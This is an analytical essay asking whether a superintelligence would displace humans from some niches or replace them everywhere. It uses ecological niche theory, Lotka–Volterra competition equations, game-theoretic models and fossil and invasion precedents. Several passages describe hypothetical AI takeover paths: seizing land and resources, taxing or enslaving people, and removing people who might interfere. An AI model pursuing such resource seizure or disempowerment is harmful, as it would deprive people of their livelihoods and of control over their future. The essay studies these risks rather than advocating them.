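# Would a Superintelligence Displace Humans from Some Niches or Replace Them Everywhere?

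## The question and its terms

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a population of them, that greatly outperforms people in virtually all cognitive domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave nearly this definition in 2014, and later writers have stayed close to it. For example, *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of whether machines could become legal persons, requires superiority in "almost all meaningful fields of activity". Such a system might take over only some of the roles and resources that people live on, or it might leave people no way to support themselves.

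In one possible future, machines run the laboratories, the banks and most of the factories. They have taken the deserts for solar power and the best ore fields for metal. Several billion people still farm, build houses, nurse the sick and trade with one another, and the machines largely ignore them. In another future, machines have also taken the farmland, the rivers and the power supply. A few million people live in a comfortable settlement where machines deliver their food. These people may be healthier than any of the farmers in the first future, but they would starve if the deliveries stopped.

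The farmers have undergone niche displacement, in which people lose some roles, resources or territory to AI but can still support themselves on what remains. The settlement is a case of global replacement, in which AI everywhere takes over the roles and resources people depend on, so that they die out or survive only because the AI chooses to keep them. Neither term is equivalent to existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

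Writers on AI have no settled words for this contrast. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model two populations that affect each other's growth and ask when both last. Their sense of "coexistence" applies equally to the farmers and the settlement. The finer distinction still matters, because in their model natural selection can favour AI that helps people but gives them too little help to survive.

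### What a niche is

The idea of a niche comes from ecology, where it has had several meanings. In *The Niche-Relationships of the California Thrasher* (1917), the zoologist Joseph Grinnell tried to explain why this bird barely ranges beyond California. Temperature set the outer limits of its range. Around Monterey, it kept to warm slopes behind the coastal conifers. Within the warm belt it lived in chaparral, a dense evergreen scrub that is open near the ground. Diet could not explain this, because the bird ate almost anything and should have been able to dig through leaf litter just as well in a forest. Grinnell argued that the thrasher needed the cover, because it had short wings and strong legs and escaped by running under low branches.

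For Grinnell, a niche was a narrow set of conditions in a particular environment. The English zoologist Charles Elton, writing a decade later, emphasized what an animal does. Colwell and Rangel (2009) recount in *Hutchinson's duality* that he gave the arctic fox and the spotted hyena "the same two niches" because both eat birds' eggs and both eat carrion. On either view, a niche is a property of the place and can be empty until a species fills it.

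Hutchinson (1957), in *Concluding Remarks*, attached the niche to the species instead. A species can survive and reproduce only within a certain range of an environmental factor such as temperature. Adding a second factor turns that range into an area, and adding a third turns it into a volume. With all *n* relevant factors included, the result is an *n*-dimensional "hypervolume", every point of which is a state of the environment in which the species could exist indefinitely. Hutchinson called this the fundamental niche. The realized niche is the part that remains to the species after competition. If $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the fundamental niches of two species, the realized niche of species 1 consists of $N_1 - N_2$, the part species 2 cannot use, plus whatever species 1 wins of the part they share.

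Hutchinson's example was a pair of small freshwater crustaceans in the British Isles. *Gammarus pulex* can reproduce two or three times as fast as *Gammarus deubeni* and appears to outcompete it where their niches overlap. *G. deubeni* tolerates more salt and survives in brackish water, which ecologists call its refuge. Such cases reflect competitive exclusion, the principle that two populations limited by the same resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely.

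A niche here is the set of conditions, resources and relations with others in which a population can sustain itself. Niche displacement leaves people a smaller realized niche, and global replacement leaves them none. The niche could vanish because AI outcompetes people under every set of conditions they can live in, or because AI alters the physical world until those conditions no longer exist anywhere. The second is possible because, as Colwell and Rangel stress, a region of niche space need not correspond to any real place.

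Borrowing the niche from ecology has limits. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) draws on the ecology of cooperation but cautions that AI is not literally another species. Justus (2019), a philosopher sceptical of the whole concept of the niche, objects that its definitions, including Hutchinson's, give little guidance for models of competition. The objection is fair, because predicting who wins requires knowing how strongly one population's use of resources reduces what another can live on, and a modeller has to measure that separately, as a competition coefficient. The niche is useful here for defining what winning and losing would mean.

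### The human niche, and economic roles

Hutchinson's definition is harder to apply to people than to a crustacean, because culture and technology keep moving the boundary of the human niche. In *Scaling the human niche*, the anthropologist Marcus Hamilton (2025) points out that the fundamental human niche could be the way of life of ancestral African populations 200,000 to 300,000 years ago, or it could be everything people do now. If a research station in Antarctica, the International Space Station and the Voyager 1 probe are also counted, the realized niche is larger than the fundamental one, which Hutchinson's scheme does not allow. Hamilton therefore defines the human niche as the range of lifestyles that the species occupies at a given time.

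By his figures, perhaps 10 million people lived on about a billion watts before farming, roughly what their bodies burned. Eight billion people now use some 20 trillion watts, most of it outside the body. New ways of life displaced many older ones, but a few societies still live by hunting and gathering.

Because the boundary moves, "sustain themselves" does not mean living at any fixed level. According to Hamilton, average energy use per person in 2014 ranged from about 200 watts in South Sudan to 26,000 in Qatar. If AI pushed a population from Qatar's level to South Sudan's, its people would lose most of their way of life but might still have a niche. The boundary can also move in people's favour, since they may find new roles as machines take the old ones.

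Most people today live by their roles in an economy and grow little of their own food. The ecologist Eugene Odum described an organism's niche as its "profession" and its habitat as its "address", and *Conceptualising research environments using biological niche concepts* notes that business studies has already adopted the idea of a niche. An economic niche is a role, such as selling labour or owning land, that earns enough to live on. "Enough" means at least the subsistence cost, which is the price of the food, land and energy that keep a person alive, so a job that pays less is not a niche. Unlike a habitat such as brackish water, an economic niche also depends on other parties, who must buy the labour or honour the title deed.

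### One test for the two outcomes

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that once computers got control, "We would survive at their sufferance", perhaps as pets. Survival of that kind counts as global replacement, because people would not sustain themselves if the AI stopped choosing to keep them. If they would, the outcome is niche displacement.

An AI might keep people around because it is kind or curious, or because its makers built it to. The test assumes that it has no such motive but leaves its other motives in place, so it still seeks energy and metal and still buys whatever is useful to it. The test does not assume that the AI is hostile and hunts people down. A test that did would be useless, because people would probably fail it in every future that contains a superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said that if machines were trying to kill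 us, "they would definitely kill us."

Discussions of AI often fail to distinguish between how many roles people lose, how much territory they lose, and whether they lose control or their lives. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) warns that even the best outcomes of building superintelligence would bring "replacement of humans in most of the most important things we do", such as planning and deciding. People could lose all of those roles and still grow wheat, but a worker with only one paying role can lose everything when that role goes. Losing territory need not mean losing roles, since a population confined to a tenth of its land may keep all its trades if that land can feed it.

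Disempowerment is a loss of control in which people can no longer shape their collective future, whether or not they survive. It can happen slowly, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) predicts that people would become "a displaced, second-class species", which describes their rank but not whether they could feed themselves.

Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks that losing control would itself be a disaster. On the republican theory of freedom that he adopts, one party dominates another whenever it could interfere at will, even if it never does, so the pets of a kind owner are still unfree. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would give people reason to wish that God did not exist, and he doubts that domination by a friendly AI would be so bad. Their dispute is about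 how good or bad a future would be, and it does not distinguish the two outcomes. A superintelligence could seize the farmers' land whenever it liked, so by Sparrow's standard the farmers are as dominated as the people in the settlement. The two groups differ in what would happen to them if the AI merely stopped caring.

### Four hard cases

An AI might keep people in a reserve that depends on deliveries from outside. This report counts that outcome as global replacement. People in such a reserve would resemble a species that the IUCN (2001), which publishes the Red List of threatened species, classes as Extinct in the Wild because it survives only in cultivation, in captivity or well outside its past range.

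A reserve whose people grow their own food behind a guarded boundary is a harder case. *Genetic rescue, the greater prairie chicken and the problem of conservation reliance* distinguishes managing a threatened population from managing the threats around it, and a guarded boundary does only the latter. But if the AI's own machines would otherwise take the land, the boundary is the AI's own restraint, and the people behind it depend on the AI's choice as much as if it fed them. Many wild species already depend on humans in this way. *Human‐mediated evolution in a threatened species?* cites an argument that a large share of protected species in the United States are "conservation reliant", meaning they need constant and perhaps indefinite human help to avoid extinction.

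A species that survives only in captivity can recover and return to the wild. The European bison was once reduced to 54 captive animals, and several thousand now roam free, according to Mongabay's *Last chance study highlights perilous state of extinct in the wild species* (2023). But a captive population can leave only if its keepers allow it or lose control of it.

People who live on dividends protected by law are hard to classify for a different reason. They do no work that is useful to machines, but they own shares in the firms that use the machines. Their classification depends on what upholds the law. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that people own. It prefers stealing the zinc to buying it, but would rather buy it than steal it and be punished. People punish theft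 only if they lose less by punishing it than they lose from the theft itself. When that condition holds and the punishment works, the AI trades. Owners who can defend their property in this way live by their own means, and the outcome is niche displacement.

Once the AI is too strong to punish, human owners may keep receiving the same dividends only because it chooses to pay them. The outcome is then global replacement, even though daily life has not changed. The ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2019), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, sees little reason to expect economic elites to escape the threat once machines outperform them in their functions. The test gives no clear answer in an intermediate case, where several AIs uphold property law because each needs it against the others. That law might also protect human owners, although none of the AIs cares about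 them and no human court could compel the AIs.

Next, an AI might tax people because it wants what they produce. In Thompson's version people cannot flee or resist. The AI can take everything at once, gaining $S$ now and only a small $s$ in each later period, because people who have lost everything produce less. Or it can take a moderate $T$ every period. With a discount factor $\delta$, the value it puts on a unit of gain one period ahead, it prefers to tax when

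$$\delta (S - s) \ge S - T.$$

With $S = 100$, $T = 40$ and $s = 10$, the AI taxes if $\delta$ is at least two-thirds. This AI spares people for the zinc and would still spare them if it had no feelings about them. People pass the test, much like a worker whose employer only wants the work done.

A species can depend on a partner and still have a niche. *On Holobionts, Holospecies, and Holoniches* describes how a tree with fungi on its roots can grow in soil too poor in phosphate for the tree alone. Humans could likewise have a niche that depends on AI, but it would be only as secure as the AI's demand for human work. Thompson bases that demand on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers do, even if it is worse at making everything. Humans have a related protection in Lo and Zhao's model, where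 AI that cannot recover from failures without human help cannot drive the human population to zero. A self-sustaining machine economy, in which machines mine, build, power and repair everything they need without human labour, would remove that protection.

The taxed case also shows a gap in the test, which draws no sharp line between people who sustain themselves and people who are kept. Thompson extends his reasoning to enslavement, with the AI as a rational slave-owner that leaves people enough to stay productive. A taxed village that grows its own food is like the tree with its fungi. Enslaved people who eat what their owner supplies are closer to a dairy cow, which earns its feed, though few would say that it sustains itself by its own means.

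People left alone on land the AI does not want are the clearest example of niche displacement, because they have a refuge in Hutchinson's sense. Thompson describes how such neglect could arise. If people produce only enough for their own subsistence, robbing them takes more energy and attention than the loot is worth, and an impatient AI ignores them. But this case counts as displacement only for the present. Hutchinson noted that his model of the niche refers to a single instant, and land that is worthless to an AI in one decade may be valuable in the next. He also admitted that conditions are much worse near the edge of a niche than in the middle, and unwanted land is likely to lie near the edge.

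The test does not depend on how many people survive. The leftover land might feed only about 10 million people, roughly the world's population before farming and one for every 800 people alive today. If they held that land by their own means, the outcome would still be niche displacement. It would also be an existential catastrophe if humanity never recovered.

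## When two competitors can coexist

A population that loses part of its niche may keep the rest or lose that too. Since the 1920s, ecologists have studied what determines which happens. Their simplest case is two species that eat the same food in the same test tube.

The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), raised two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled creature that eats bacteria, in small tubes of salt solution. Every day he replaced the liquid and added a fixed dose of bacteria that could not multiply there. This kept the food supply constant, much as the supply of sunlight is for the living world. He also removed a tenth of each culture, counted the *Paramecium* in it, and threw the sample away.

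*P. aurelia* levelled off at a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* at 64 when each grew alone in the weaker of two media. Doubling the bacteria they ate roughly doubled both figures, so food limited their growth. When the two species grew together, they spent the first five days taking up unused food, by which time *P. aurelia* had reached about 65 units and *P. caudatum* about 25. A unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, so the mixture ate as much as $65 + 1.64 \times 25 = 106$ units of *P. aurelia* would, which was all the food there was. After that, either species could grow only if the other shrank, and *P. caudatum* shrank until it was gone.

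In the textbook account in Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, *P. caudatum* died out alongside *P. aurelia*, which also ate floating bacteria, but survived alongside *P. bursaria*, which ate mainly yeast.

### The exclusion principle

Ecologists often call competitive exclusion "Gause's principle". The biologist Garrett Hardin thought the name undeserved in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960), because Gause never stated the principle clearly and credited others with the theory. Joseph Grinnell had stated it plainly in 1904, when he wrote that if two species have much the same food habits, "one will crowd out the other."

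Hardin wrote that "Complete competitors cannot coexist". He meant that if two populations that do not interbreed live in the same territory and occupy exactly the same niche, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the other will eventually die out. Hardin compared this to a bank that pays one depositor 2 percent interest and another 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes half of each depositor's money. The depositor earning 2.01 percent eventually ends up with everything, but if the two start with equal savings, it takes some 7,000 years for one to have even twice as much as the other.

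Hardin called ecological difference necessary for coexistence, but it may not be sufficient. AI does not eat wheat, so people and AI are not complete competitors, but that does not guarantee that both would last.

An experiment cannot refute the competitive exclusion principle in isolation, because when two similar species live together, ecologists infer that they have missed some difference between them. Hardin accepted this and pointed out that nobody can test Newton's first law in isolation either.

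### The competition equations

Competition coefficients come from equations that Vito Volterra, an Italian mathematician, and Alfred Lotka, an American one, developed in the 1920s and 1930s. Let $H$ be the number of people and $A$ the amount of AI, each in any convenient unit. The Lotka–Volterra competition equations are then

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = r_H H\left(1 - \frac{H + \alpha A}{K_H}\right), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = r_A A\left(1 - \frac{A + \beta H}{K_A}\right).$$

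The growth rates $r_H$ and $r_A$ are how fast humans and AI grow when both populations are small. The carrying capacities $K_H$ and $K_A$ are the levels at which each population would stop growing if the other were absent. The competition coefficients measure how much the two overlap. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the number of people whose place one unit of AI takes, and $\beta$ is the amount of AI whose place one person takes.

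To see whether people survive, imagine that AI has filled the world to its own capacity and only a few people are left. With $H$ close to zero and $A = K_A$, the first equation makes human numbers rise if

$$\alpha K_A < K_H.$$

The left side is the number of human places that AI takes at full size. By the same reasoning, a little AI can grow in a world full of people if $\beta K_H < K_A$. When both inequalities hold, each population recovers whenever it becomes scarce. They settle where both growth rates are zero, at

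$$H^* = \frac{K_H - \alpha K_A}{1 - \alpha\beta}, \qquad A^* = \frac{K_A - \beta K_H}{1 - \alpha\beta}.$$

There are four possible outcomes:

| | AI can grow when scarce ($\beta K_H < K_A$) | AI cannot ($\beta K_H > K_A$) |
|---|---|---|
| **People can grow when scarce** ($\alpha K_A < K_H$) | Both persist | People exclude AI |
| **People cannot** ($\alpha K_A > K_H$) | AI excludes people | The starting numbers decide which one survives |

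In experiments spanning more than a decade, the biologist Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle together. According to Hardin, one species always eliminated the other, but under some conditions the winner varied. The bottom right cell of the table gives one possible explanation. Chance is another, and Hardin left the matter open.

Gause's own experiment was a borderline case. He took his coefficients, 1.64 and 0.61, from the amounts of food the two species ate. Because 1.64 times 64 is 105, both inequalities become equalities, and the equations alone would allow any mixture of the two species that used up the food. *P. aurelia* won because Gause removed a tenth of the culture for each daily count. It multiplied faster, so each time it regained more than it had lost.

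### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world could support 10 units of people (billions, say) or 100 units of AI. Each unit of AI takes the place of 0.05 units of people, and each unit of people takes the place of 0.5 units of AI. Then $\alpha K_A = 5$, which is less than 10, and $\beta K_H = 5$, which is less than 100. Both populations persist, with people at

$$H^* = \frac{10 - 0.05 \times 100}{1 - 0.05 \times 0.5} = \frac{5}{0.975} \approx 5.1$$

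and AI at about 97.4. People have lost roughly half their numbers and live on what remains, which is niche displacement.

If AI's capacity grows while both coefficients stay the same, humans in the model persist at about 2.6 when that capacity is 150 and at 0.5 when it is 190. From 200 upward, they die out. Growth alone can therefore turn displacement into replacement, even though each unit of AI does no more harm than before.

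This result depends on the kind of growth. If AI expanded only into places that people cannot use, such as the asteroids, each new unit would take nothing from people and the average $\alpha$ would fall. If AI's capacity grew tenfold while $\alpha$ fell tenfold, $\alpha K_A$ would stay at 5 and people would stay at about 5. Human capacity could also grow. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.05, people persist if AI's capacity is less than 20 times their own, so if new technology doubled human capacity to 20, AI would have to pass 400 before it excluded anyone.

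The model also gives a rough estimate of how fast humans would decline. Suppose the human population can grow by at most 2 percent a year. If AI has filled a capacity of 220, a small remaining human population would halve about every 350 years, so much else could happen in the meantime. At a capacity of 1,000, it would halve about every nine years.

### How competitors avoid exclusion

*P. caudatum* and *P. bursaria* coexisted because different foods limited their populations. Armstrong and McGehee (1980), in *Competitive Exclusion*, trace how ecologists turned Volterra's result for a single resource into a general rule that *n* species cannot coexist on fewer than *n* resources. The rule holds for populations that stay at fixed levels. If growth responds to food along a curve instead of a straight line, populations can cycle, and more species than resources can then persist. Having as many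 resources as species does not guarantee coexistence. Two species that share nitrogen and phosphorus can both last only if each can get by on less of one nutrient than its rival can.

Competitors can also divide a single food supply. In 1958 the ecologist Robert MacArthur published a study of five closely related warbler species that seemed to contradict competitive exclusion, because they all ate insects in the same New England conifer forests. He divided the trees into zones and timed how long the birds spent in each. One species fed mostly near the tips of the high branches, and another fed lower down and closer to the trunk. The species also differed in how they hunted and when they nested. Each species therefore depleted its own feeding zone more than the others'.

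Separation can be much coarser than that. Gause argued that closely related species coexist in nature because each wins under different conditions, as the two crustaceans did in fresh and brackish water. A weaker competitor can also survive by reaching empty habitat first and moving on when the stronger one arrives. People could hardly rely on this strategy against machines that build and travel faster than humans do.

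In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, Hutchinson (1961) asked why many species of floating algae can live together in a nearly uniform lake while competing for the same scarce nutrients. Competitive exclusion implies that only one species should eventually remain. Hutchinson answered that the lake never reaches that final state. He reasoned that if one species takes about as long to replace another as the seasons take to change conditions, the advantage shifts before the replacement is complete.

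Changing conditions would help people only if the advantage sometimes swung back to them. Steady improvement in AI moves it in one direction only. Human numbers might fall more slowly than technology advances, but that difference in speed would not help people.

The ecologist Peter Chesson brought these mechanisms into one framework by separating niche differences from fitness differences. Niche differences make each species hold itself back more than it holds back its competitor, so that whichever becomes scarce gets some relief. Fitness differences are differences in overall competitive ability, and they favour the same species whether it is scarce or common. In the equations above, niche overlap is $\rho = \sqrt{\alpha\beta}$, and the ratio of human to AI fitness is

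$$\frac{\kappa_H}{\kappa_A} = \frac{K_H}{K_A}\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{\alpha}}.$$

Both populations persist when

$$\rho < \frac{\kappa_H}{\kappa_A} < \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

In the worked example, the overlap is only 0.16. The fitness ratio starts at 0.32, so AI is about three times as strong a competitor as people, and people survive. When AI's capacity reaches 200, the ratio has fallen to 0.16 and people are at the point of exclusion, even though the overlap has not changed.

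Wanting different things does not guarantee that humans and a superintelligence could coexist, although people often offer this as a reassurance. In terms of Chesson's distinction, different wants make $\rho$ small, but the larger the AI's advantage, the smaller $\rho$ has to be for both to persist. By definition, a superintelligence has a large advantage in most of what people do.

### When one competitor is designed

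The coefficients that all these calculations treat as constants changed with conditions even in Gause's tubes. When he grew *Paramecium caudatum* with another single-celled animal, *Stylonychia mytilus*, each *Stylonychia* took the place of 5.5 *Paramecium*, while each *Paramecium* took the place of only 0.12 *Stylonychia*. In a richer medium with wild bacteria, *Paramecium* strongly held back *Stylonychia* and was itself almost unaffected. The victory of *P. aurelia* over *P. caudatum* also depended on the food. The bacterium that Gause fed them gave off wastes that slowed *P. caudatum*, which bred faster than *P. aurelia* when that bacterium was absent.

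An AI could change its coefficients on purpose. A species that runs short of food has to wait for natural selection to alter its diet, and selection often favours individuals that avoid the contested food. Engineers, or the AI itself, could redesign a machine in months to use whatever resource was cheapest. $\alpha$ would fall if that resource was desert sunlight, and rise if the most convenient place to build was flat, well-watered farmland. Nothing in the model makes the two niches move apart.

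At present, rather different resources limit people and machines. Pueyo notes that human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, whereas most machines need minerals that are becoming scarcer. This looks like the *P. bursaria* case, in which each side has its own limiting resource. But he also argues that sufficiently advanced technology could use energy to recover dispersed minerals and reproduce the useful properties of biological goods. Energy would then be the only limiting resource. Solving its shortage of metals would therefore make an AI compete with people more directly.

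Planning is harder to fit into the equations. A population of *Paramecium* grows until hunger stops it. An AI might stop well short of its capacity because further growth did not serve its goals, which would leave people with more than the model predicts. It might also seize land decades before needing it, or remove people because they could interfere, and the equations have no term for either. People can plan too, and might cap the amount of AI or defend a territory.

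There might also be many AIs competing with one another, as the algae in a lake do. This could limit their total growth, but their effects on people would still add up. Suppose that ten AI populations each live on a separate resource, with a capacity of 30 and the same effect on people of 0.05 per unit. Each would take 1.5 of the 10 human places, so all ten together would take 15 and leave no room for people.

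The equations are useful for checking arguments, but they cannot forecast how many people would survive a superintelligence. For example, anyone who expects people to keep a niche while AI expands a thousandfold has to explain why the harm per unit of AI would fall, why human capacity would rise, or why the expansion would stop.

### Models of humans and AI

Some recent models drop the assumption that the two sides only compete. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, apply evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population. One of their examples is the Hawk–Dove game, in which aggressive "hawks" and peaceful "doves" compete for a resource. They use it to predict a balanced mixture of the two strategies.

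The balance depends on how much harm fighting does. In the standard game, if a resource is worth $V$ and losing a fight does harm $C$, the share of hawks settles at $V/C$ when $C$ is larger than $V$. If $C$ is smaller than $V$, everyone plays hawk. In the standard game, two hawks are also equally likely to win. A superintelligence that expected to win with little damage to itself would have little reason to play dove, so the game supports coexistence only while people can make a fight damaging to it.

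Somyajit Chakraborty's *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* starts from mutualism, a relationship in which both sides gain. Humans supply resources such as data, energy and maintenance, and AI supplies prediction, memory and physical work. Chakraborty scores each human-AI pair from 0 to 1 on how well each one's supplies match the other's needs. Better matches raise the condition of both, while conflict lowers it and governance restrains AI's development. Chakraborty proves that if the restraining forces are strong enough relative to the mutual benefits, the system settles at the same equilibrium from any starting point.

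This result is weaker than it sounds because the paper defines a "coexistence equilibrium" as any state in which change has stopped. The proof alone therefore does not guarantee that people are doing well in that state, or that any exist. A further result rules out negative values, but only under extra assumptions.

Chakraborty also simulated a simpler version with four quantities: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. Of 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance, 52.5 percent led to coexistence and 40.5 percent to domination by AI. The other 7 percent ended in a stagnant state with little benefit to either side. The initial level of AI development mattered most, and high levels usually led to domination. In a separate comparison, removing governance cut an index of coexistence from 0.99 to 0.32, and excessive governance cut it to 0.35 by stifling AI's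 development.

The 52.5 percent is a share of a grid, not a probability, because Chakraborty did not estimate the parameters from data. "Domination" is a broad label. It measures AI's advantage over human viability and governance, so it could describe both the farmers who live on land the machines ignore and the settlement that depends on deliveries. The simulation does show that the same rules can lead to opposite outcomes from different starting points, as in the bottom right cell of the table. Lo and Zhao go further by letting AI's behaviour towards people evolve.

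In the competition equations, mutualism corresponds to a negative $\alpha$. If each unit of AI added 0.05 human places instead of taking them, people in the worked example would number about 14.6 instead of 5.1, and further growth in AI would raise the figure. The sign of a coefficient can change. In the first days of Gause's experiment, *P. caudatum* grew better beside *P. aurelia* than it did alone, apparently because the bacteria were too dense for it and its competitor thinned them out. Gause put the coefficient at about −1 for this period. As the food ran down, the coefficient rose to about 0.61 and *P. caudatum* began to decline.

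## What happened to species that met stronger competitors

Nobody can yet measure how strongly a superintelligence would compete with people, so some writers reason from precedent. They argue that more capable species displace less capable ones, so a superintelligence would displace people. A superintelligence would by definition be more capable than people, at least cognitively, so the argument depends on whether more capable species do displace less capable ones.

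### Marsupials and gorillas

The computer scientist Bill Joy brought one version of this argument to a wide audience in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". Moravec's example was South America, which he described as a continent of marsupials, the group that includes kangaroos and opossums. By Moravec's account, when the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems came south and eliminated almost all the marsupials in "a few thousand years".

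In a completely free market, Moravec expected superior robots to do the same to people. Robot industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space, raising prices until people could no longer afford to live. Robots would then replace humans everywhere without needing to attack anyone. But Moravec saw some "breathing room", because governments could tax the robots' output and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time. People would have this niche only as long as they could enforce the taxes.

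The other version compares people to apes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the gorilla problem, and asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy among machines much more intelligent than they are. The research group AI Impacts lays out the reasoning in *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024): when humans and other animals want the same land, humans usually get it, because they are more cognitively capable; AI will overtake humans in cognitive ability; therefore humans will lose control over the future, which will lose most of its value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes the argument as an aid to intuition but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

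The gorilla version has a weaker conclusion than Moravec's. Gorillas do not control their future, but most still find their own food in the forest. Their situation is a precedent for disempowerment and perhaps for niche displacement, but a further argument would be needed to show that humans would be replaced everywhere.

AI Impacts also lists the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any obvious sense. This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence alone brings dominance, but the argument concerns species that want the same things, and elephants and moths want almost none of the same things. Another objection is that calculators are better than everyone at arithmetic but have no power over anyone, though a superintelligence, by definition, would not be limited to such a narrow skill.

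The third objection, which is harder to answer, is that humans may dominate other species because they store and share knowledge through culture, not because individual humans are so clever. If so, an AI would have to outdo a whole civilization, not just one person, to become as dominant as humans are now. But AI systems can already learn from what people have written and copy what they learn to one another, so the objection does not rule this out.

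If a "superior competitor" is simply whichever species won, Moravec's claim is true by definition and predicts nothing. Testing it requires evidence, apart from the victory itself, that the winner was superior, and evidence that the winner caused the loser's decline.

### The American interchange

South America was an island continent until a land bridge joined it to North America about 3 million years ago, although *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* (2025) cites evidence that some species crossed earlier. Species then moved in both directions, an exchange biologists call the Great American Biotic Interchange.

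Moravec was wrong about which mammals lived in South America. The native hoofed mammals, sloths and rodents were placentals, like the newcomers from the north, and more than a hundred species of opossum, which are marsupials, still live in the Americas. The sparassodonts fit his story best. These extinct relatives of the marsupials included the continent's top mammalian predators. Some resembled foxes, and one had sabre teeth. Cats and dogs from the north later filled similar roles, so biologists long assumed that they had outcompeted the sparassodonts.

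Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators*, tested that assumption with 352 fossils of 66 sparassodont species. They estimated how fast species appeared and died out, allowing for gaps in the fossil record. Extinctions began to outpace new species about 17 million years ago, about 10 million years before the first northern carnivores, omnivorous relatives of the raccoon, arrived. Cats, dogs and weasels came only after the last sparassodonts had died out, about 3 million years ago.

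Tarquini and colleagues also found that the rates did not correlate with the number of species of northern carnivores, or of native rivals such as the flightless "terror birds". The rates did correlate with the variety of prey, the climate and the rise of the Andes. A competitor that had not yet arrived cannot have been the cause, but these correlations cannot cleanly separate the other possible causes, because a colder climate could have killed both predators and prey.

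The sparassodont *Thylacosmilus atrox* and the cat *Smilodon*, both sabre-toothed predators, look like the best candidates for direct competition. *No evidence for niche competition* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) compared the past climates at 156 fossil sites. On a scale from 0 to 1, the climatic niche of *T. atrox* overlapped by 0.34 with that of one *Smilodon* species and by 0.10 with that of another. Even the pair with the greater overlap probably never met, since *T. atrox* lived only in Argentina, where nobody has found that *Smilodon* species. The evidence is thin, because the main comparison used only 28 fossils.

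*Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals* (Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) analysed 19,878 fossil occurrences across the whole fauna to find out why northern mammals did so much better in the south than southern mammals did in the north. The two groups were about equally likely to cross. In the Pleistocene, when most of the crossing took place, about 0.65 of northern genera and 0.60 of southern genera dispersed per million years, a difference within the margin of error. The northern immigrants also did not diversify faster after they arrived.

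The difference arose because extinction left fewer southern animals to go north. Between the late Miocene and the Pliocene, before the exchange peaked, the number of native genera fell by 52 percent in South America and by 25 percent in North America. Carrillo and colleagues suggest several causes, including a cooler, drier climate and perhaps a meteorite impact in Argentina about 3.3 million years ago. For the southern hoofed mammals, they find predation more plausible than competition, because these animals had not evolved alongside placental carnivores. In *QnAs with Juan Carrillo* (Azar, 2020), Carrillo called the story of less competitive southern mammals "oversimplified".

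The sparassodonts died out everywhere, but this took some 14 million years and competitors probably didn't cause it. The native hoofed mammals also died out, the last of them around the end of the most recent ice age. Other southern mammals survived, including sloths, armadillos, opossums and the relatives of the guinea pig, and 45 percent of South American mammal genera today descend from northern immigrants. These changes took millions of years, not the few thousand that Moravec gave.

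In the fossil record, a species that pushes another out can look much like one that moves into an empty niche. The northern carnivores seem to have moved into empty niches, as an AI would if it took over land after a war or a pandemic had emptied it.

### Foxes, rats and island plants

Introduced species offer a more direct test, because people have moved thousands of them and often recorded the results. Sax and Gaines, in *Species Invasions and Extinction* (2008), found that predators brought to islands have driven many native animals extinct, whereas competition from introduced plants has caused few extinctions of native plants. Oceanic islands now have almost exactly as many naturalized plant species as native ones. Because most of the native species have survived, the total number of plant species on these islands has roughly doubled.

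Introduced predators such as foxes, cats and rats account for four-fifths of the vertebrate extinctions that biologists have linked to invaders, according to The New York Times (2008). Dov Sax explained to the newspaper why predators cause more extinctions than competitors: "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives". A predator can follow its prey into a refuge, but a competitor wins only where conditions suit it, so the loser may keep the rest of its range, as the brackish-water crustacean did in Hutchinson's example.

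An invader may not be to blame even where a native species has vanished. Gurevitch and Padilla (2004), in *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?*, questioned how often biologists had shown that invaders caused the extinctions. Ricciardi (2004), in *Assessing species invasions as a cause of extinction*, summarizes their argument that native declines and invasions often coincide because something else, such as habitat destruction, promotes both.

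Later counts still give invaders a large role. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (2020) reports that invaders are listed as a cause of 261 of 782 animal extinctions and 39 of 153 plant extinctions, more than any other cause. Most lists name several causes for each species, so these figures do not resolve Gurevitch and Padilla's objection. According to the same review, alien predators are far more likely than alien competitors to cause extinctions, which fits the pattern Sax and Gaines described. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* (2016) found no conclusive case in which alien plants alone had driven a native plant species extinct. Of 196 plants threatened by alien plants, only 17 faced no other recorded threat.

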